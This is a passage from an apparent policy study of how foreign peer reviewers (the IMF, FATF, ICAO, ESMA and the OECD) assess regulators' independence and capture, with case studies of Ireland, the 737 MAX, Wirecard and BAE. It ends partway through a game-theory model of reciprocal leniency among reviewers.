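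The IMF had once been blunter about Irish property. In 2000 its economists pointed out that no industrial country in the previous twenty years had seen house prices rise so fast without a later fall. Prices dipped slightly in 2001 and then rose rapidly again. By 2007 the staff agreed, without reservations, that a soft landing was most likely. Some feared raising another false alarm after their early warnings had not come true, and worries about alarming the markets may also have played a part. The Irish authorities did not have to pressure the staff, because for several years events had seemed to prove the authorities right.

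### Were the Irish assessors unusual?

Goldsbrough and his team studied 25 countries' assessments in depth and surveyed officials and IMF staff. They thought well of the FSAP overall. They found that it had improved the IMF's understanding of banking, that officials mostly respected the assessment teams' expertise, and that in some rich countries it had allowed discussion of subjects that had been taboo.

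Yet several of their criticisms could have been written about Ireland:

- Many assessments treated stress tests as a "black box" and gave simple messages about the strength of the banks, with too few warnings about poor data.
- Assessors generally distinguished rules as written from rules as applied, but often did not make enough of the institutional weaknesses that kept rules from working.
- They paid too much attention to the number of principles a country met.
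- The main findings were reasonably candid but in cautious language, and some lost their force when IMF staff summarised them for the annual report on the country's economy.

An earlier banking crisis, in the Dominican Republic, broke out less than a year after an FSAP, and the IMF's subsequent report and Board discussion had not reflected the assessment's key messages. Goldsbrough asked for clearer "health warnings" on stress tests in the same year that the IMF told Ireland its banks could withstand severe shocks. Ten years later, Donovan wrote that the Irish report had lacked "health warnings".

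In Iceland, the assets of three large banks had grown to several times the country's annual income. An IMF team that updated its assessment in 2008 warned of high and rising vulnerabilities, but also reported that the banks met the minimum requirements and that stress tests suggested resilience. All three banks collapsed that October, before the IMF had published the assessment, so depositors could not read even this qualified warning in time.

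The IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) was voluntary, and the United States, where the crisis began, had never taken part. Goldsbrough calculated that voluntary participation had left out 20 to 25% of the countries that were important to the world's financial system or had vulnerable banks. Even a muted report might have given American critics of the regulators findings to cite.

Any criticism in the IMF's assessments might also have been very muted. In 2011 the Independent Evaluation Office examined the IMF's wider record before the crisis and blamed its failings partly on groupthink and a belief that large advanced economies were unlikely to suffer a major crisis. IMF economists had felt uncomfortable challenging the authorities of those countries, who had better data and large staffs. The evaluators suggested that this was perhaps "intellectual capture". It resembles the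 cultural capture described earlier, except that here the reviewers had come to think like the regulators.

### Do good grades mean sound banks?

If the Basel grades measured supervision well, banks in highly graded countries should be safer on average. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache tested this in 2010 with data on more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries. They measured each bank's safety by its Z-score, which compares its capital and profits with how much those profits fluctuate. A higher score means it would take a more unusual loss to wipe the bank out. They found no robust link between a bank's Z-score and its country's compliance grade, whether they used the overall grade or its components. A similar measure for whole banking systems showed no link either.

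An earlier study by the same two economists and Thierry Tressel was slightly more encouraging. It found that credit agencies rated banks' financial strength higher in countries that complied with the principles on the information banks must report and disclose.

The null result weakens the case for treating a good grade as evidence of a good supervisor, but it does not prove that supervision is useless. A Z-score calculated in good years can make a reckless bank look safe, as Anglo's profits did, and countries with fragile banks may have worked hardest to improve their rules. The most likely explanation, judging from Ireland, is that assessors graded powers that the supervisor had but did not use.

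### When a country cannot refuse

In 2010 the IMF made stability assessments compulsory for 25 jurisdictions with systemically important financial sectors, including the United States. A 2021 review expanded the list to 47. According to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* page, these members should now have an assessment every five or ten years, depending on how easily trouble there could spread abroad. The programme remains voluntary for other members.

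A government subject to compulsory IMF assessment can no longer stay out as Washington did, though it can still stay out of the IRRS. The penalty for delay is modest. The IMF (2026) publishes a list of members whose regular economic consultations or compulsory assessments are more than 18 months late. A government that accepts the assessors on time and then ignores their findings does not appear on the list.

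Two bank failures in March 2023 tested the new arrangement. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in California, and the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS. The IMF had published assessments of Switzerland in 2019 and the United States in 2020. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size during 2020 and 2021, so most of its dangerous growth came after the assessors had finished. The next assessment was years away.

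Supervisors in both the United States and Switzerland had seen trouble. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had been slow to appreciate Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses and then had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank still had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, said that it had reached the limits of its legal powers with Credit Suisse, and asked for the power to fine banks. The American case in particular resembles the Irish regulator's years of inconclusive letters. An assessor would have to pick some old warnings and find out what the bank did about each to detect this habit.

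More recent assessments do address independence directly. The IMF published one of Canada on 1 August 2025, after missions in late 2024 and February 2025, according to Mondaq. It urged Canada to strengthen the operational independence of its bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, and to free the office's budget from political interference. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *IMF Publishes 2025 Financial System Stability Assessment for Canada*, rejects the advice as unworkable in a parliamentary democracy and a response to no practical problem. Canada can also reject it without penalty. The recommendation concerns interference by politicians, whereas the Irish regulator's trouble was mostly with bankers, who could telephone a senior official without going through a minister.

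## How do FATF evaluations put pressure on governments?

Canada could turn down the IMF's advice on its bank supervisor without consequences. But a country that does badly enough in a FATF mutual evaluation goes on a public list that foreign banks consult when they decide whom to do business with. FATF, founded in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its nearly forty members, mostly large or rich economies, evaluate one another against those standards. Nine regional bodies do the same for other countries, which brings the total to 205 jurisdictions, according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*.

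FATF evaluations cover police, prosecutors and company registers as well as regulators, so independence is only a small part of what they assess. They are relevant here mainly because they carry a consequence, unlike the IAEA's reviews and, for the most part, the IMF's.

### How an evaluation works

Assessors grade a country in two ways. For "technical compliance", they check whether it has the laws and powers that FATF's 40 Recommendations require, and grade it on each Recommendation from compliant to non-compliant. For "effectiveness", they check whether the system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", such as keeping criminals from hiding behind companies, and grade each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low. These labels sound milder than their definitions. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that a moderate grade means the country needs major improvements.

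FATF's procedures (2024) place the burden of proof on the country, which must demonstrate both that it complies and that its system works. If officials cannot produce figures or cases, the country's grade should be lower. The IMF's team in Dublin had no such rule to apply when it did not receive the supervisory data.

At least seven months before the assessors visit, the country submits its laws and its own account of its risks. FATF also invites other members to describe how well the country has cooperated with them, so a foreign prosecutor who has waited years for bank records can complain. The country sees the comments and may answer them. The assessors then choose which areas to examine most closely. They try to agree on these with the country, but they make the final decision.

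An assessment team usually has five or six experts, including at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement, with support from FATF staff. Three reviewers from countries other than the assessors' own check the draft. Every FATF member must supply people for this work, and any member that has not contributed enough by June 2031 will have to pay a charge. Because the assessors' own countries will also be assessed by other members, countries could go easy on each other.

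FATF visits are long for peer review. In November 2025 the team evaluating Canada spent three weeks there, held more than 80 sessions and interviewed about 700 people from government and business, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026). By comparison, Lacoste's team had six days in Japan.

After visiting a country, the assessors draft a report and exchange comments with the country. The draft then goes to the plenary, the meeting of all FATF's members, where the country can argue for better grades before the members adopt the text. Assessors visited the United States in March 2026, the plenary adopted their report in October, and FATF published it on 1 December.

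### What assessors can ask about independence

The notes to FATF's Recommendations require bank supervisors to have enough operational independence to be free from undue influence. They set stricter requirements for a financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, analyses them and passes the results to the police. The unit must be able to decide what to analyse and whom to tell, and to use its resources without undue interference from politicians, the rest of government or industry. Without this independence, a minister could protect a friend by having the unit ignore a report.

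The standard is weaker for lawyers, accountants and estate agents. Governments may leave the supervision of these professions to a professional body if that body can make its members comply. A country can therefore let a profession supervise itself without breaking any Recommendation. In Britain, more than twenty professional bodies supervised lawyers and accountants this way. RUSI's *Unfinished Business* describes the government's current overhaul of that system.

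Assessors can ask who appoints and dismisses the head of a financial intelligence unit, or who approves its budget. They can also ask how many inspections a supervisor carried out, which penalties followed and whether the companies then changed their behaviour. FATF's outcome on supervision covers penalties directly, so an assessor following it in Dublin before 2008 would have had to ask about them, which the IMF's team did not do. Under FATF's procedures, assessors should be able to see documents, "redacted if necessary", but they have no power to seize any.

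ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026) lists the case of TD Bank, a Canadian bank, among the American successes in FATF's 2026 report on the United States. The bank had processed more than $400 million linked to a laundering network without reporting it in time, and it paid about $3.1 billion in American penalties. In 2024 Canada's own anti-laundering agency fined the same bank about C$9 million, for different failings and under a law with low maximum fines. FATF's report on Canada, published in September 2026, found the country only partially compliant on the supervision of both banks and professions.

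A single grade can hide uneven supervision. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) graded the supervision of banks and professions together, and gave the United States a grade of moderate. The assessors thought supervision of banks and securities firms was robust, but found no comprehensive supervision of professions such as law and accountancy. The current round grades the two separately. In 2026 the United States did well on the financial sector and got a grade of low for the professions.

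The same 2016 report rated the United States fully compliant on financial intelligence units. The American unit, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), is a Treasury bureau that also writes rules for companies. The rating covered FinCEN's work as an intelligence unit, so it did not indicate how freely the bureau would decide on those rules.

### From a bad report to the grey list

After an evaluation most countries go into regular follow-up, and weaker ones into enhanced follow-up, which is more intensive. Countries with the worst results go to FATF's International Co-operation Review Group, which prepares decisions on listing. In the round before the present one, a country qualified if it met any of these tests:

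- a grade of partially compliant or non-compliant on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations
- the same on three or more of six key Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record keeping and suspicious transaction reports
- a low or moderate on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two lows
- a low on six or more outcomes.

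FATF's members considered a lower threshold for the round that began in 2024, and rejected it.

A country that qualifies for the grey list first gets a year of observation to fix the faults (AML Intelligence, 2022). If it makes too little progress, FATF agrees an action plan with it and places it "under increased monitoring", the official name for the grey list. To get off the list, the country must complete the plan and pass an on-site check. The black list is for the most serious cases, and in October 2026 it held Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Since October 2024, FATF has normally skipped the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk.

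According to FATF (2022), the new round of evaluations runs on a six-year cycle, down from about ten years in earlier rounds. Each country receives a short list of priority actions and has three years to complete them. If it fails, it automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of concern.

The lists change at almost every plenary. In 2025 FATF added Laos, Nepal, Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands, and removed countries including South Africa and Nigeria. In February 2026 it added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026), and in June it added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). In October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global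 action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) adds that FATF warned Vietnam, already on the grey list, about its slow progress.

### Does listing change what governments do?

FATF cannot fine anyone, but its lists matter because banks use them to judge risk. This is why the FACT Coalition, an American campaign group, calls banks "unofficial market enforcers" of its findings. A bank in New York that holds an account for a bank in a listed country has to consider how well that country supervises its banks. It may ask more questions, charge more or close the account. Banks do this largely by choice. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that grey-listing does not by itself oblige American banks to apply stricter checks to every customer with a link to the country.

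The political scientist Julia Morse studied this pressure in a 2019 article and a 2022 book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*. She tracked when governments criminalized terrorist financing in the form that FATF requires. Countries listed by FATF did so sooner than comparable unlisted ones, and the effect was greater where a country depended more on international finance. This fits her argument that governments respond to the reaction of banks and investors as well as to embarrassment. A regulator's critics can therefore expect pressure to fail where a government needs little foreign money, since it has less to lose.

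In 2021, IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold tried to measure how grey-listing affects capital inflows, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Listed countries differ from unlisted ones in many ways that also affect investors, so Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to select which of a large number of country characteristics to control for. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, with declines in direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending and similar flows.

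That is a startling figure, perhaps as much as many of these countries attract in an ordinary year. An earlier study by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records of payments between banks and found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change, and the study found limited evidence of an effect on trade or other flows. The two studies measure different things, but it is hard to see how so much capital could disappear with so little effect on other flows. Governments often come under scrutiny when their institutions are deteriorating in other ways, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effects of that decline from the effect of listing. Listing probably does real harm, but 7.6% looks like the high end of the plausible range.

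Grey-listing may worry a finance minister even without a precise estimate of its effects. FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024 with an action plan that covered financial supervision, investigations and enforcement. Two years later the country had completed the plan, strengthening its supervision of banks and increasing money-laundering investigations and prosecutions, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). Few IAEA recommendations have led to so much change so quickly. It is less certain that a government will keep enforcing its new rules after it leaves the list.

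### Laws that nobody uses

FATF has been very good at getting laws passed. According to i-AML's summary of FATF's own stocktake, 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. The stocktake also found that many countries still struggled to prosecute difficult cases or stop criminals from using anonymous companies.

FATF's standards on anonymous companies require firms that set up companies to establish who their customers are. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this rule by posing as consultants who wanted confidentiality. They e-mailed 1,793 company-formation firms in 177 countries and another 1,722 in the United States, varying the wording at random. In the wider project, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), firms did not ask for proper identification in nearly half of the replies, and asked for none at all in about a fifth.

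Firms in tax havens obeyed the rule more often than firms in rich OECD countries, perhaps because the havens had spent years under threat of listing. Mentioning the international standards in the e-mail did not make firms noticeably more careful, but mentioning the American tax authority did. The experiment covered only e-mail exchanges, and some firms might have asked for a passport before completing a sale. But it measured what firms did without relying on governments' accounts, which a visiting team can rarely do.

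Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter were more critical of the evaluations themselves. In a 2014 study of the previous round, they found that assessors paid close attention to formal compliance and offered little evidence that the rules had reduced crime. By then FATF had added the 11 outcomes, partly to answer such criticism. In 2018 the three found that assessors still made little use of data to judge results. FATF assessors now judge what a country does with its powers, which the Basel grades often did not reflect, but their judgments are still expert opinions about cases that the government has mostly chosen.

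The two kinds of grade can diverge, as they did for American rules on company ownership. In 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant on the Recommendation about identifying who owns companies, and low on the matching outcome. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, which required millions of companies to report their owners to FinCEN. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) then raised the technical grade to largely compliant.

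In March 2025, under a new administration, FinCEN exempted all domestic companies from beneficial ownership reporting, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (Mondaq, *US Corporate Transparency Act Beneficial Ownership Reporting Permanently Curtailed*, 2026). FATF's assessors compared the 32 million companies that the law was meant to cover with the estimated 11,667 foreign companies now reporting each year. They found that the United States had not shown that the narrower scope was "proportionate" to the risks (quoted in Pycraft, *FATF US evaluation 2026*, 2026). They rated the Recommendation partially compliant and the outcome low again. Part of the technical downgrade may reflect a stricter standard, since the new round uses updated rules.

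FinCEN gave reasons for the exemption, including privacy and data security, and many commenters on the interim rule had asked it to delete the reports already filed. There is no evidence in the record that an industry steered the decision. Still, foreign reviewers publicly told a powerful government that its rule-maker had cut back a law without a good risk-based justification, which was more direct than most of the reviews described so far.

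### Are the decisions political?

Critics have long accused FATF of listing weak countries and sparing strong ones. It has never put a G7 country on the grey list. The obvious example is the United States, which controls the world's main currency. FATF's 2016 evaluation found that the country had failed on anonymous companies and on the supervision of professions, but FATF did not list it.

The published grades show that FATF followed its criteria in that decision. In 2016 the United States was partially compliant or non-compliant on ten Recommendations, when review required twenty. It was rated low or moderate on three outcomes, when review required nine. It came closer to the threshold on the six key Recommendations, where it fell short on two, customer checks and suspicious transaction reports, and a third would have qualified it for review.

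FATF's criteria may be unfair to poor countries. Each of the 11 outcomes counts equally, so a country with excellent prosecutors and sanctions officials can earn enough good grades to make up for a serious gap, such as allowing anonymous American companies that can help hide money stolen anywhere in the world. Poor countries have fewer agencies that might earn such grades. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in October 2026 that assessors had rated 84% of outcomes in the least developed countries as low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. At that month's plenary, FATF agreed to tailor assessments for countries with little capacity.

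Leaving the list involves more judgement, because members must decide whether a country has done enough. FATF listed the United Arab Emirates in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after visiting the country and finding that it had completed its action plan. Campaigners objected that Dubai was still a haven for illicit gold and Russian money. In April 2024 the European Parliament refused to let the European Commission take the Emirates off the EU's own high-risk list, and the EU did not remove the country until 2025. The Emirates had increased fines and prosecutions, so the disagreement does not prove that FATF gave way to a rich Gulf state. An action plan also covers only the faults that the evaluation found, so a country can complete it while other problems remain.

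Russia's case was openly political. Its FATF membership has been suspended since 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine (FATF, 2026). FATF gave the war as its reason and did not rely on a new evaluation. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but FATF has not agreed. Its members were willing to exclude a government for its general conduct, but they kept that decision separate from the lists, which are difficult to change when members disagree sharply.

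Some governments have also boasted of influencing FATF's decisions. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that India had helped keep Pakistan on the grey list. He may have been claiming credit for something that would have happened anyway, since Pakistan had real faults to correct before it left the list the next year. But a remark like that lets any listed government dismiss an unwelcome finding as a rival's work.

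In its defence, FATF says it applies the same standards and published procedures to everyone, uses outside reviewers to keep reports consistent, and requires evidence before it changes a country's status. Its record partly supports this. It has listed its own members, including Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa, as well as the wealthy financial centres of Monaco and the United Arab Emirates. The 2026 report on the United States also kept its criticism of company ownership, even though the country is a founding member and has a seat in the plenary that adopted the report.

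Before the result, *Money Laundering Bulletin* asked in *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* whether the United States would ever be grey-listed. The evaluation gave it high or substantial grades on nine outcomes, so it went into enhanced follow-up and stayed off the list. In a press release, the Treasury presented the result as recognition that the American system was effective. Even a listing might have applied little pressure, because foreign banks can hardly stop dealing with New York. FATF has asked Washington to end the exemption for Americans within three years. Meanwhile, Pycraft reports, FinCEN has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of the roughly 15 million ownership reports that exempt companies had already filed.

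## When have foreign reviewers exposed a regulator's lack of independence?

FATF's assessors told the United States that it had weakened its rules on company ownership, but nobody had asked them to examine whether anyone had pressured the rule-makers. Foreign reviewers did examine such pressure in three other cases, involving British prosecutors in 2008, the American aviation regulator in 2019 and the German financial regulator in 2020. Each time, they published findings that embarrassed a powerful government, but only after the damage had happened.

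### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a software function called MCAS, acting on a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane in 2017, and in June 2019 it chartered an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine that certification. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA's members had worked on the MAX.

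The FAA took the rare step of inviting nine foreign regulators to examine its mistakes in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX. It needed their review because other countries normally accept much of its certification work instead of repeating it, and most had grounded the plane before the FAA did.

The panel met for four weeks between May and September 2019 and spent two weeks reviewing certification documents held by Boeing. Its charter did not require consensus, which often softens reports, so it could forward a recommendation that only some members supported.

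American law lets the FAA delegate checks to qualified private individuals. Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people for this purpose, and some of its engineers approved parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, but the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's unit had only 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and it delegated more as work went on. The FAA initially kept the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated those too. Boeing had designed MCAS for high speeds but extended it to low speeds during flight tests, and the panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after that change. The panel believed that FAA involvement would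 probably have led to a safer design.

The panel also reported "signs of undue pressure" on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. They had to try to resolve any difficulty within Boeing's unit first, and had to give the unit a summary of any conversation with the FAA's experts.

This evidence concerns how Boeing treated its own employees, but it bears on capture because those employees were making the regulator's decisions. The panel suspected that the FAA had too few experienced engineers but did not explore whether the agency had also been too deferential. A committee of the US House of Representatives, which obtained internal records, went further in September 2020, describing FAA managers who overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on another model.

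Routine audits had given no such warning. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, audits how each state oversees aviation safety and publishes the share of its questions on which the state is rated satisfactory. The United States scored roughly 90% after a visit in 2007, far above the world average. That visit came before the arrangement with Boeing's unit, which dates from 2009, so the comparison is a little unfair to ICAO. But its audits cover everything from pilot licences to airports, so a shortage of engineers in one Seattle office would hardly change an average over hundreds of questions.

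FAA (2021), a summary of the agency's work on the MAX, includes a separate section on the panel's report, alongside the recommendations of American accident investigators and others. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it and setting penalties for managers who interfere with them. Both provisions fit the panel's concerns, though Congress could also draw on its own investigation. Three years later, an expert panel created by the same law found that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against these employees.

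### What BaFin told the finance ministry

On 22 June 2020 Wirecard, a payments company in Germany's leading share index, announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing. Three days later the European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU body that brings together national securities regulators, to examine how Germany had supervised the company's accounts. Unlike an IAEA mission, the review did not require a request from Germany.

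A private panel known as FREP examined companies' accounts first. BaFin, the state financial regulator, could ask FREP to examine a company, and could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. ESMA used a new fast-track procedure, in which a team of its own staff and experts from national regulators graded both bodies against ESMA's guidelines. Those guidelines call for independence from government, companies and auditors.

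ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) identified at least 17 reports on Wirecard from BaFin to the finance ministry between 2016 and 2020, 14 of them in the last two years of that period. Some were very detailed, and some reached the ministry before BaFin had acted. BaFin conceded that this much reporting was unprecedented but said the case was exceptional. The reviewers found no evidence that the ministry had tried to steer BaFin, but they saw a "heightened risk" of this because the ministry had the chance to object to any step it disliked.

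The finding is cautious, partly because the reviewers could not see everything. BaFin showed them the reports on a screen but would not hand over copies, citing confidentiality. They also did not get a full list of telephone calls between BaFin and the ministry, which matters because a ministry that wanted to discourage an investigation would more likely telephone than write.

ESMA's reviewers found that a few members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard shares or derivatives between 2018 and mid-2020. A superior reviewed each trade for inside information, but BaFin kept no current record of what its staff owned and said the law did not allow it to. None of the staff who supervised accounts had traded in Wirecard. ESMA concluded that BaFin only partially met the guideline on independence, while FREP fully met it.

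ESMA reviewed only accounting supervision, so it did not cover the evidence that most strongly suggested BaFin was close to Wirecard itself. In February 2019, after the *Financial Times* had reported suspected fraud at Wirecard, BaFin temporarily banned investors from placing new bets on a fall in the company's shares. It later filed a criminal complaint that named two of the newspaper's journalists. BETTER FINANCE (2020), an investors' group, regretted that ESMA had not looked into BaFin's handling of the newspaper's warnings, and Giegold (2020), in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*, called the framework of such reviews narrow. The investors' complaint is only partly right, since ESMA did criticise both German bodies for neglecting press reports. But ESMA was badly placed to judge the ban, because it had issued a favourable opinion on it in 2019.

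Germany acted fairly quickly. BaFin's president left in early 2021, and a law passed that year abolished the two-tier system, strengthened BaFin's powers to investigate accounts and restricted private trading by its staff. ESMA had asked for tighter trading rules, but the finance ministry had circulated a first draft of the law in October 2020, shortly before ESMA reported. The review therefore did not start the reform, though it may have helped the bill progress. BaFin remained under the supervision of the ministry, which had less reason to hurry on this issue because it was partly responsible for restraining itself.

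### Ministers, prosecutors and a fighter contract

The OECD's review of Britain concerned prosecutors and ministers more than a regulator, but the difficulty was similar. An official body had to decide whether to pursue a large company when the government would rather it did not.

In December 2006 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) dropped an investigation into alleged bribery by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems in its Al Yamamah contracts with Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials had reportedly threatened to stop cooperating with Britain against terrorism. Under Article 5 of the OECD's anti-bribery convention, national economic interest, relations with another state and the identity of those involved must not influence such decisions. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery, in which the convention's members review one another, decided on an extra examination of Britain (OECD 2007). As a party to the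 convention, Britain had to accept it.

Examiners from Canada and France sent the British government 125 questions and spent three days in London in April 2008. The government left many unanswered, including some about the BAE case. A year earlier, Transparency International's *UK actions on Saudi defence contract are blow to Anti-Bribery Convention* (2007) had reported that the government had publicly admitted withholding key information from the group.

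A lawsuit rescued the review. Two campaign groups, Campaign Against Arms Trade and The Corner House, had challenged the SFO's decision in court, and the government released internal papers during the case. According to Campaign Against Arms Trade's *International watchdog criticises cancellation of BAE investigation* (2008), the High Court ruled the decision unlawful in April 2008, and the House of Lords reversed that ruling in July.

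The papers showed that in 2005 the Attorney General's office asked ministers for their views on the public interest and quoted Article 5 in full. Ministers replied that the article might not apply at such an early stage, and warned that Saudi Arabia could take its order for Typhoon fighters elsewhere. In December 2006 the prime minister, Tony Blair, acknowledged Article 5 in a note to the Attorney General, then mentioned the difficulty the case was causing for the Typhoon negotiations. Yet in March 2007, while these papers were still secret, the government told the Working Group that any such views were "of no consequence", because the SFO's director alone took the decision.

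The director assured the examiners that commercial arguments had not affected him. The OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008) notes this assurance but also records how exposed he had been. He never consulted the security services directly about the threat, and relied largely on the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia, who had apparently taken part in the fighter negotiations. Soon after he and the Attorney General publicly disagreed about the strength of the case, his appointment was renewed for only one year, and the government did not explain why.

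*International Watchdog Criticises Cancellation of BAE Investigation* (2008), by the campaign group The Corner House, claimed that the Working Group had found Britain in breach of the convention for dropping the case. The examiners had been more guarded. They declined to decide whether Article 5 allows for national security considerations, and focused on how poorly the government had looked for alternatives to stopping the investigation.

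Transparency International's *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) pointed out that Britain had been promising a law against foreign bribery since June 2000. The Working Group had asked for new legislation in 2003, 2005 and 2007. This time the group demanded a written progress report at each of its meetings and warned that business partners and development banks might have to scrutinize British companies more closely. Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. The Act created a separate offence of bribing a foreign official, made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery, and removed the need for the Attorney General's consent to prosecutions.

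The Working Group deserves some of the credit. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, was already close to finishing its proposals when the group reported. But the government had referred the subject to the Commission in March 2007, shortly before it was due to account for itself to the Working Group. Only fifteen months earlier, it had insisted that the existing law was good enough. The timing suggests that the group's reviews had some effect even before 2008.

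Ministers gave up less of their own power. The group had asked Britain to rule out directions from the Attorney General in individual foreign bribery cases. A 2009 protocol kept a power to stop a case on national security grounds, the reason given for ending the Al Yamamah investigation in 2006. The SFO never reopened that investigation.

### Why these reviews got further

Scandal made these reviews hard to refuse and gave the reviewers a single aircraft, company or investigation to follow from beginning to end. The IAEA's team in Tokyo never had such a case. Earlier reviewers had noticed some of the same weaknesses, but they were warning of what might go wrong and couldn't yet point to a case in which it had. In 2017 ESMA warned that confidentiality rules obstructed the exchange of information between BaFin and FREP, and in 2005 the Working Group questioned the Attorney General's role in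 bribery prosecutions.

A narrow question limits what reviewers address, as ESMA's silence on the complaint against the journalists shows. Access to files mattered at least as much, but it varied widely. Hart's panel read Boeing's documents at length, ESMA's team read BaFin's reports on a screen, and the OECD's examiners depended heavily on papers that others had extracted.

### Did the reviewers find anything new?

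These reviewers arguably only gave official confirmation of what journalists and victims had already shown. In March 2019, before Hart's panel existed, the *Seattle Times* reported that Boeing's safety analysis had understated the power of MCAS and that FAA managers had pressed their engineers to delegate more. In May it reported pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The *Financial Times* had spent years reporting on Wirecard, and the German government had disclosed BaFin employees' trading in answer to a parliamentary question some months before ESMA reported. In the British case, the most damaging documents came from the campaigners' lawsuit.

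The objection is largely right about the facts in Britain and partly right about those in Germany and the United States. ESMA added a count of BaFin's reports to the ministry and a judgement by fellow regulators that reporting in advance was inappropriate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review added more. It traced the missing safety analysis through successive versions of the software and disclosed that the FAA's Boeing office had interviewed the company's delegated engineers and recorded a finding of undue pressure. This is worse than if the FAA had missed the problem, because it shows that the regulator knew.

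Official standing also helps foreign reviewers. BaFin could treat reporters as suspects, but it could hardly do the same to a team of European regulators. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the panel's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among the world's aviation authorities. Losing primacy has practical effects, as when European regulators made their own assessment of the redesigned MAX and cleared it about two months after the FAA did.

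The objection is stronger when nothing has visibly gone wrong yet, because a team then has to work out for itself which files matter. Journalists, crash investigators and litigants had told these reviewers which files to ask for.

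## Why do reviewers go easy on the regulators they review?

Reviewers who have the right files may still choose to leave some of their findings out of the report. One reason is that their own regulator is often the next to be reviewed. In reciprocal leniency, reviewers soften their findings because those they review will later review them. This can happen without a secret agreement, as long as each side expects the other to remember how it was treated.

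### A game with two regulators

In a simple model, regulators A and B take turns reviewing each other, one review a year, with no set end. Both have real faults, so an honest report would be harsh. A reviewer who writes a harsh report gains 2 points, for the satisfaction of doing the job properly and a reputation for rigour. The regulator that receives it loses 5 points, for embarrassment at home and trouble with the minister. Neither side gains or loses anything from a soft report.

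If A reviewed B once and never met B again, A would write a harsh report and gain 2 points. But B reviews A next year and may retaliate with a harsh report, in which case A gains 2 points now and loses 5 next year. Let *d* be the weight A gives to a point next year compared with a point today, including the chance that the next review happens at all. A harsh report then benefits A only if 2 is greater than 5*d*, so *d* must be below 0.4. The threshold is the same if A and B keep retaliating forever, because each later pair of years repeats the same gain and loss.

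B's threat is believable because, once A has broken the truce, B has no soft treatment left to protect and earns 2 points by being harsh in return. Two regulators who care about the future can therefore stay soft indefinitely, which harms the public, who are not players in the game. Harshness can also be stable. If each regulator expects the other to be harsh whatever happens, neither gains by holding back, so a group that is used to being blunt can stay that way.

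Three changes to the rules alter A's choice:

- **Random teams.** Suppose 20 regulators take part and the organisers draw each reviewer by lot. B now has about a 5% chance of reviewing A next time, which cuts the expected cost of a harsh report from 5 points to about 0.26. The lottery fails if other members punish harsh reviewers on B's behalf.
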